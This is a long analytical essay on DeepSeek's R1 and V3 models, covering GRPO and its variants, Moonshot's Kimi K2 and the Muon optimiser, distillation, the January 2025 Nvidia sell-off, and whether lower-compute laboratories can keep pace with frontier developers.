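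A correct answer to an easy question teaches a model little, so the training method compares the reward for each answer with the expected reward. The difference is called the advantage. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method, a second network called a value model estimates the expected reward from a partly written answer. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it uses a lot of memory and compute. The expected reward is also very hard to estimate for long answers, because the model in training may later reject what it has written so far.

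DeepSeek had introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024. It has no value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case, and GRPO scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the training. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems some of the time, which is one reason Erdil thought that getting a good base model was most of the difficulty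 in making R1.

GRPO then adjusts the model to maximise the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD,

where A is the answer's advantage and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The formula rewards the model for making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip function limits how much it can gain from one large change. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, determines how much the drift counts.

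DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a much smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was therefore mostly cost and convenience, so laboratories that could already afford PPO had less to gain from it. Other developers still adopted GRPO quickly in 2025.

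R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek trained V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning again. It then returned to the base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples and released them. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME without reinforcement learning of its own, compared with 79.8% for R1.

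Before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost, Erdil estimated that the reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million. He had to guess the number of answers per step from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and his total of 524 million answers was about a hundred times too high. R1-Zero still cost about a fifth of his estimate, so each answer must have taken far more computing time than he assumed, probably in part because the answers were longer.

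### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with OpenAI's published results for o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

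R1 and o1 were about equal at mathematics and programming, the easiest subjects to check automatically. R1 was much weaker at recalling facts, which reinforcement learning on mathematics and code was unlikely to fix. Erdil found 11 tests with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. He suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

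The prices were much further apart, at $2.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek and $60 for OpenAI. Erdil attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, because DeepSeek was selling access at close to the cost of running the model. The 96% lower price is poor evidence of how much more efficient R1 was.

Training compute is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly all of it for V3. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage. On those numbers, DeepSeek got a similar model with a tenth of the compute. But GPT-4o came out about seven months before V3, and methods improved between the two releases. Seven months of progress would account for a factor of 1.9 at the threefold annual improvement from the earlier example, or 3.8 at a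 tenfold rate. The remaining factor of about three to five would reflect some combination of DeepSeek's own advantage, R1's weaker knowledge, and any error in the o1 estimate.

### The sell-off of 27 January

DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December, and share prices had barely moved. R1 came with a free app that soon topped Apple's US download chart. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by $593 billion. According to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*, this was more than double the previous record for a one-day loss, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Nusca (2025) reported that other chipmakers' shares also fell by double-digit percentages.

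Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) attributed the rout to fear that a cheap Chinese model could threaten American dominance of the industry. Investors had two worries. If DeepSeek could sell a model like o1 for a twenty-seventh of the price, OpenAI and its competitors might struggle to charge enough to recover their costs. And if good models needed few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Only the second worry directly explains a fall in Nvidia's shares, since a chipmaker can prosper even when competition erases its customers' profits.

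R1 surprised people by displaying all of its reasoning, a feature that had little to do with its training cost. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports that people found the full reasoning fascinating and sometimes got more from it than from the final answer, though it describes the small team and budget as even more remarkable. Amodei also suspected that the visible reasoning was a main cause of the attention. Displaying it was a product choice that OpenAI could also have made.

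### Breakthrough or expected progress

Much of V3 was already familiar to specialists. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts in language models back to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. MLA also dates from 2024, when DeepSeek used it in V2. Some engineers questioned how many of V3's techniques were new, but Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* rates the model as extremely good for the compute it used.

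Amodei went further and argued that V3's cost was to be expected. He compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train about a year earlier. If training costs fall by a factor of four each year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute, so a model of its quality should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, because R1 essentially replicated o1.

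Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but his argument works if it was below about $45 million, eight times V3's $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, slightly behind the trend. The conclusion also depends on his twofold allowance for quality, which he based partly on Anthropic's internal tests. Without that allowance, the expected saving would be fourfold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend at the same $30 million.

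Among open-weight models, however, V3 was far ahead of the efficiency trend. It appeared five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and matched it with about a twelfth of the compute. An efficiency gain of fourfold a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8 in five months, and a gain of tenfold a year would reduce it by 2.6. Some of the gap reflects Meta's choice of a conservative design, but Meta was the leading open developer, and the rest of the field had learned from its models.

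V3 may well have been a breakthrough for open-weight developers but roughly in line with the pace of progress at the closed laboratories, which kept their methods private. Erdil's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. If so, DeepSeek's publications gave other developers methods that a few companies may already have had, and the leading companies had less to learn from the publications than Meta did.

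Amodei granted that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings. He also described a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. R1's training cost of $294,000 supports this, since it fell within the spending range in which he expected huge gains.

The opportunity might be brief. A tenfold increase would bring the cost of R1's reasoning training to about $3 million, which is less than DeepSeek spent on V3's run. A second tenfold increase would bring it to $29 million, or five times V3's cost. If such increases came every four months, as Epoch AI found for o1 and o3, a laboratory with DeepSeek's budget for a single run would have trouble keeping up within a year unless it found further savings.

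Amodei also argued that cheaper training makes American export controls more important, because the country with more chips still comes out ahead if every saving goes into better models. He denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. His denial is less convincing for the work on communication between chips, because the H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek put great effort into reducing the traffic over them. The controls are a less likely explanation for GRPO and MLA, which would save money on any chip.

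### Whether efficiency reduces demand for chips

Nvidia's shares fell because investors reasoned that a laboratory able to train the same model with a tenth of the chips would buy fewer chips. Amodei called the fall "baffling", arguing that companies spend such savings on better models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox, which comes from the observation that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it.

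Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with his analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency does reduce total energy use. Drivers with more economical cars mostly just save money, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more. No general law settles what will happen with AI. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things when its price falls. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, spending on it changes roughly in proportion to

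price^(1 − σ).

If a better method cuts the price to a third, spending rises by 73% when σ is 1.5 and falls by 42% when σ is 0.5.

Epoch AI gave two reasons to expect σ to be above one. The first is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described, in which a better method makes a large training run more rewarding. This applies only if the method still works at large scale, as Epoch AI expected of MLA and V3's version of mixture of experts. Distillation would raise chip demand much less, because it mainly makes existing capabilities cheaper. The second reason is that cheaper AI can replace other inputs, especially human labour. Americans spent about 0.6% of GDP on computing hardware and about 60% on labour, so a large amount of spending could shift to AI.

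Reasoning models also need substantial computing power after training. R1 was cheap to train, but it generates thousands of tokens before it answers a difficult question, which takes chip time on every such question.

The history of computers supports both sides. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since someone who owns a good phone gains little from a second. It concedes that the same could happen to AI if progress stalled at about the level of chatbots. Nearly everyone would then have a good enough model, and a method that halved the compute needed would also halve spending on it.

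Demand showed no sign of saturation by late 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). These totals include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and nobody can observe what the four companies would have spent if DeepSeek had never published its methods; they might have needed even more chips. Even so, demand rose, whereas investors in January 2025 had feared it would fall outright.

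Optimism alone could also have raised spending, and Chang notes that investors were still waiting for returns. However, Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the companies' October results. Microsoft was the only one of the four companies to lower its forecast that month, cutting it by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity it had ordered.

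## 2025: other laboratories take up the new training methods

OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1 when it released a preview in September 2024, but competitors worked it out. In November DeepSeek previewed R1 and Alibaba published the weights of a reasoning model called QwQ, and in December Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. xAI and Anthropic followed in February with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

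OpenAI therefore had reasoning models to itself for about two months, and its main American competitors took three to five months to release their own. Epoch AI suspects a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces the others that the goal is worth a serious effort. The method may have spread faster than the products. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although Anthropic did not release a reasoning model for another five months. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so release dates are only a rough guide to how long copying takes.

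### GRPO and its variants

The DeepSeek-R1 paper described a training method that other laboratories could follow. Many open-weight developers started from GRPO, DeepSeek's method of scoring each answer against other answers to the same question, and most of them changed it.

In March 2025 ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, from which it learns nothing under GRPO, and draws new ones until the batch is full. In June Mistral used GRPO for Magistral, its first reasoning model, but dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. In July Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO, which compares the old and new probabilities of a whole answer instead of each token. The token-by-token comparison was unstable in mixtures of experts. An updated model may send the same token to different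 experts, which makes the token's probability jump for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer.

Moonshot trained k1.5 with its own method instead of GRPO. Like GRPO, the method made its main saving by doing without a value model, and it compared each answer's score with the average score for the same question.

DeepSeek continued to use GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its next major model, describes using the method to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. But DeepSeek had published GRPO in early 2024, and by mid-2025 its Chinese competitors had versions that fixed some of the method's faults, so any lead it had given DeepSeek was over.

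### Why the first gains came cheaply

Followers could catch up for little money in early 2025 because reinforcement learning on language models was still in its steep early phase. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes improvement with an S-shaped curve. For example, a model might start at 20%, with a ceiling (A) of 60% and a slope (B) of 1. C_mid is again the compute that delivers half the improvement.

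| Compute spent | Share of improvement | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 9% | 24% | |
| C_mid | 50% | 40% | 16 points |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 56% | 16 points |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 60% | 3 points |

The last tenfold increase uses another 90 times C_mid and adds about three points. With a slope of 2, the model would reach 99% of its improvement at ten times C_mid, but it would still level off at 60%.

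One possible cause of this flattening is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem half the time, 16 attempts almost never all succeed or all fail, so nearly every group is useful. At a success rate of 90%, all 16 attempts succeed 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), and at 98% they all succeed 72% of the time. Likewise, if the model solves a problem only 2% of the time, 72% of the groups contain no right answer. A model that trains on a fixed set of problems therefore learns from fewer and fewer of them, because it has mastered some and cannot get started on the rest. DAPO leaves the useless groups out of training steps, but the chips still have to generate them. New problems at the right difficulty help more, which fits the jump that *RLVE* produced in a model that had stopped improving.

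The budget limit slows progress further. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts growth in total training compute at about fourfold a year. Once reasoning compute can grow no faster than that, the next tenfold increase takes about 20 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3. If the model has also passed the middle of its curve, the longer wait brings a smaller gain. A laboratory that cannot afford the increase can still compete by finding a method with a higher ceiling or a better supply of problems, but a richer rival can then copy the method.

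### A DeepSeek design with a trillion parameters

Moonshot borrowed more openly from DeepSeek's architecture. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July 2025. K2 is a mixture of experts with multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's way of compressing the model's memory of earlier text. Moonshot trained it on Nvidia H800s, the chips DeepSeek had used. The paper compares K2's design with that of DeepSeek's V3.

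| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Selectable experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts that each token uses | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Bai and colleagues chose the two main changes after small-scale experiments. They kept eight experts active, varied the total number, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. A model with 32 total experts for every active one, the ratio in DeepSeek's V3, needed about 15% more compute than a model with 48, the ratio in K2. A model with 16 needed 39% more than the model with 48.

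The cut in attention heads makes K2 cheaper to run. With a text of 128,000 tokens, using 128 heads instead of 64 would have raised its computation per token by 83%. In tests, doubling the heads lowered the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot chose 64 heads because it wanted K2 for agents, which build up a lot of text as they carry out long tasks.

Moonshot also tried to get more out of the same text by having a language model rewrite passages in different styles. An early version of K2 trained ten times on the original passages scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored 28.9%. Bai and colleagues published this result too, and reported that they used at most two rewrites of each passage in practice.

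K2 took 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly less than V3. Seven months after DeepSeek's report, a competitor had adopted the design, tested and improved it, and published the improvements, which DeepSeek could then use.

Other laboratories had adopted MLA, but DeepSeek itself replaced it within a year of K2's release. *DeepSeek-V4* uses two new kinds of attention instead. MLA shrinks the stored entry for each token, whereas V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into one, so there are also fewer of them to store and search. For a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a tenth as much memory as its predecessor, V3.2.

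### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

K2 used a different optimiser from V3. After each batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. The optimiser converts the gradient into changes to the parameters. For years nearly all laboratories used AdamW, which treats each parameter separately and scales its change according to the size of its recent gradients.

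Keller Jordan and several other researchers published Muon in late 2024. It treats each matrix of weights as a whole. A matrix of changes combines many independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon gives all of them about the same strength, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. If *G* is the gradient and *W* the weights, each step in the version that Moonshot later used is

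*M* ← μ*M* + *G*,  *W* ← *W* − η(*O* + λ*W*),

where *M* is a running total of recent gradients and *O* is *M* with its singular values equalised and its overall size adjusted. The settings μ and η control how long the total remembers old gradients and how large each step is. The λ term, which the original Muon lacked, pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

Finding the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon instead applies the formula

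*x* → 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

five times to the whole matrix, using only multiplication and addition, which chips do quickly. The formula acts on every singular value at once. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then moves around between about 0.7 and 1.1. That is close enough to 1 for training.

Jordan's group tested Muon in public speed contests. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimiser cut the record time for training a small image classifier on one chip from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. They also report a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Both models are tiny, and many earlier optimisers had also looked promising at that size.

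#### Moonshot's twofold claim

Moonshot found that the original Muon's advantage shrank as models and training runs grew. Its February 2025 report, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), traced this partly to weights that kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer hold them precisely. Moonshot fixed that problem with the λ term. Muon's step size also varied with the shape of the matrix, so Moonshot rescaled the steps to match AdamW's usual size, which let developers reuse the settings they had already tuned for AdamW.

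With both repairs in place, Liu and colleagues trained models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed for the same result, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model with a small version of V3's architecture, and compared it with a matching model trained with AdamW after each had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored higher on HumanEval, a programming test (37.2% to 29.3%), and on MATH (19.8% to 16.1%). The two were level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Moonlight was slightly worse on one reasoning test.

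The twofold gain was measured on small models, and Moonshot's fitted curves in the same report suggest that it would shrink as models grew. With C as training compute, the prediction error was 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW. AdamW's error falls slightly faster, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio of Muon's compute needs to AdamW's by about 9%. K2 used nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the experiment. If Muon needed 52% as much compute as AdamW at the top of the tested range, it would need about 74% as much at K2's scale, for a gain of 1.4. Because the published exponents have only two significant digits, rounding alone could put that gain anywhere between 1.1 and 1.6.

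#### Smaller speed-ups in a stricter comparison

In September 2025 four Stanford researchers reported a much smaller advantage in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). They compared AdamW with ten newer optimisers, including Muon, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately and trained the models on one to eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

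Wen and colleagues found no optimiser more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. With eight times the standard amount of training text, Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast for the largest, and two other new optimisers, Soap and Kron, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute many claims of twofold speed-ups to weak baselines. They doubled AdamW's speed on a small model just by changing the learning rate in a common recipe that dates from GPT-3.

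This explanation does not obviously fit Moonshot's result. Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings at each size and then used the same ones for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW if anything. The amount of training text may matter more, since Moonshot's scaling experiments stayed near the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, while real models are trained on far more. Moonshot trained K2 on 475 tokens per active parameter, though the standard ratio comes from models that use all their parameters and may not apply to a mixture of experts.

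Other measurements from 2025 fall on both sides.

| Study | Muon's gain over AdamW | How the gain changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (February) | about 1.9 | fitted curves narrow slowly with compute |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) (May) | 1.1 to 1.2 | constant or larger with bigger batches |
| Wen and colleagues (September) | 1.3 to 1.1 | falls as models grow |
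| *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) (September) | 1.9 to 2.1 | rises slightly as models grow |

The May study reports its result as 10% to 15% fewer tokens, and the last study reports 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute; the table converts both into gains. The dispute matters for competition between laboratories because, if frontier effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 1.9-fold gain equals three months of growth and a 1.1-fold gain about two weeks. Measuring the gain at full size would require training a model like K2 a second time with AdamW. The evidence leans towards a gain well below twofold at that scale, because the most carefully tuned comparison found that the gain shrinks as models grow, and Moonshot's own curves suggest the same.

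#### Who adopted it

K2 needed one more repair, because attention scores grew too large in a trial run with 53 billion parameters. These scores determine how much weight the model gives one token when processing another, and they passed 1,000, a level that can ruin a training run. The usual remedy is to normalise the queries and keys that produce the scores, but this is impossible with MLA, which never computes the full keys when the model runs. Moonshot had combined a DeepSeek architecture with a new optimiser, and the combination made the problem worse than either did alone.

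Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, tracks the highest score in each attention head. If that score, *S*, exceeds 100, the software multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(100/*S*). For a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with QK-Clip and saw no sudden jumps in the error.

According to the PyTorch project, whose software most laboratories use to train neural networks, Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. GLM-4.5 came out in the same month as Moonshot's flagship model, K2. Moonshot had published its repairs in February, so by the time K2 was ready, a competitor had a large model trained with the same family of optimiser.

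DeepSeek then used Muon for most of V4's network, crediting both Jordan's group and Moonshot. It ran the formula for ten passes instead of five, with different coefficients in the last two to bring each singular value almost exactly to 1. Liu and colleagues had tried ten passes of the original formula and found no improvement in the model, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek's change helps. DeepSeek left out QK-Clip because V4's new attention design allows the usual normalisation.

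Muon is now available to anyone. PyTorch includes it and documents a setting that follows Moonshot's version. Nvidia supports it in its training software and measured very little loss of speed compared with AdamW on a model with K2's design. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists half a dozen further variants from other groups. A company with a hundred thousand chips can switch Muon on as easily as Moonshot can, without having to solve the problems Moonshot already solved.

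A laboratory benefits from switching to Muon only if it trains a new model from the beginning. When Moonshot used Muon to fine-tune one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the result was no better than with AdamW, and it scored four points lower on grade-school mathematics. How quickly a laboratory adopts Muon therefore depends on how often it starts a large training run.

### Distillation: learning from a stronger model

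The methods described so far help a laboratory train on ordinary text and problems. Distillation replaces some of that material with another model's output. In the original form, developers train a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token in a text. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone. If the teacher gives one word a 60% chance and another 35%, the student can learn that both are reasonable, while a finished sentence contains only one of them. Without the teacher's weights, a developer usually has to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

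DeepSeek trained its six small models, based on Qwen and Llama, on written answers. Epoch AI describes the method as distillation from full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. Results for the four Qwen2.5 versions show how much of the larger model's ability each size retains.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
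| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Small models retain reasoning habits better than scientific knowledge. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses most of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Measured from the 25% that guessing yields, it keeps only 19% of R1's margin, while the 32-billion-parameter student keeps 80%. R1 has about as many active parameters as the largest student has in total, but its full 671 billion parameters give it far more room for facts.

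At about 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples come to four billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Distillation gave the 32-billion-parameter student R1's reasoning without a reinforcement learning run, but it still required a trained base model. Training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3 took.

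Distillation can also reduce the compute needed to pre-train the smaller student model. Epoch AI calculates that a distilled Qwen model matches an ordinary one on GPQA with several times less pre-training compute, and on MATH with at least hundreds of times less. Gains on single tests can mislead, because a developer may choose training examples that resemble the test. For broad ability, Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models provide further evidence. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the presumably much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini versions do worse on tests of knowledge. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times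 smaller.

A laboratory can also be its own teacher. For V4, DeepSeek first trained the separate specialists and then merged their skills into one model through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teachers supply their probabilities for each token it wrote. Training reduces

Σ *p*_student × log(*p*_student / *p*_teacher),

summed over the possible next tokens. The quantity is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. Since the student practises on its own attempts, it gets corrections for mistakes it actually makes, which a teacher's perfect answers might never contain. This kind of distillation needs no access to a rival's model, and no rival can cut it off.

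### One gain, or a new one with every teacher

Researchers disagree about whether distillation gives only a one-time gain. Some argue that small models improved suddenly when developers began distilling them, and that the effect then stopped growing. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash is better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the large models improved by about as much, so the gap between student and teacher stayed about the same. On this view, only a better distillation method would produce a further gain.

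The opposing argument is that a 50-billion-parameter model distilled from a 2026 frontier model should be better than one of the same size distilled from a 2024 frontier model. The price of any given level of ability therefore keeps falling, even if nobody improves the distillation method.

The two arguments can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a leader has 100 units of effective compute and a follower has 10, and distillation raises the follower to the equivalent of 40. If both have twelve times as much a year later, the leader is at 1,200 and the follower is at 120 without a teacher, or 480 with the new one. Distillation quadruples the follower's effective compute both times, but the leader is still 2.5 times ahead. The follower's competitive position improves only once, and it has to distill from each new generation to keep that gain, while users of its model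 see steady progress.

If the follower kept its student at 10 units and still reached 480, the gain from distillation would have grown to 48-fold. The Qwen results make that implausible, because students lose more the smaller they are relative to the teacher. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of abilities. Better teachers probably give small models further gains, but smaller ones each time unless the students grow too.

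### Whether copying closes a tenfold gap

Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It could invent methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than it helps the leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little compute invent faster, because testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of it. Scarcity may still lead them to take risks that a leader would avoid in a very expensive training run, and DeepSeek showed good judgement about what to try when it developed MLA and GRPO. But early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models also all came from Google and OpenAI.

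Leading and poorer laboratories copy each other. Leading laboratories read poorer ones' papers and hire their researchers, and open releases make this easier. In 2025 and 2026, Moonshot used DeepSeek's architecture, DeepSeek used Moonshot's optimiser, and DeepSeek's V4 included a small change to attention that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI. It is harder to see what closed laboratories took from DeepSeek, because they publish so little. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI would not need to spend so much on experiments if copying gave them everything.

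A method that works better for small models would give the poorer laboratory a lasting gain, but Muon's effect would be small. Even if it gave a poor laboratory a 1.3-fold gain and a rich one a 1.1-fold gain, a tenfold gap in effective compute would shrink only to 8.5-fold. The largest known gains favor large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixtures of experts cut it by a factor of about 7. It classes both as methods that help mainly at large scale.

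However, that last point is weaker than it looks, because laboratories like DeepSeek are no longer small in absolute terms. The paper places the main benefits of mixtures of experts above 10²³ FLOP, and training V3 took over thirty times that. A method that works better at larger scale favours the leader only if its gain is still growing between the follower's scale and the leader's.

The best reply to Epoch AI is that, although copying alone leaves the ratio at ten, the ratio does not show how far behind a model is in practice. Kimi K2 came out in the same month as Grok 4, which took about 165 times as much training compute. With compute growing twelvefold a year, that ratio corresponds to a lag of two years, but the actual lag was much shorter. K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, compared with 48.9% for o1 from the previous December, and users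 of a popular comparison site ranked it fifth among all models. Epoch AI notes that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which confirms that compute is a poor predictor of performance when methods differ this much.

The gains from the three routes also multiply. If distillation cuts a tenfold gap to about 3.3, and the follower's methods are half a year ahead, worth another factor of 1.7, the leader is only 1.9 times ahead, a lag of three months. The half-year lead in methods is a generous assumption, and without it the lag is six months. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's lag in reasoning at about three to six months. A customer may well accept a model that is a few months old if it is much cheaper or comes with its weights.

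Epoch AI concedes much of this. It calls distillation the most convincing route and does not rule out that poorer laboratories could compete at the frontier, though it thinks they probably cannot. The disagreement is mostly about whether staying a few months behind counts as keeping up. Whether a follower can stay that close also depends on what the leaders choose to sell. If they kept their strongest models to themselves, the follower in this example could no longer distill from them and, even with its half-year lead in methods, would end up eight to nine months behind.

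## 2025 to early 2026: Chinese companies copy open release while Meta steps back

Rivals could copy DeepSeek's decision to publish weights much faster than its training methods, because a company with a finished model only had to upload it and choose a licence. Even Baidu, the Chinese search company, promised less than four weeks after R1's release to make its next Ernie models open-source from 30 June. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were the only viable path, according to RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025).

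On an earnings call a few days later, Robin Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open-sourcing can greatly help adoption". He also cited "deep confidence in our technology leadership", according to Li Dan (2025). Baidu had been among the first Chinese companies to offer a chatbot like ChatGPT, but ThePrint reported that Ernie had struggled to win users. When Baidu published ten versions of Ernie 4.5 that summer, The Decoder described their benchmark results as strong but not the best.

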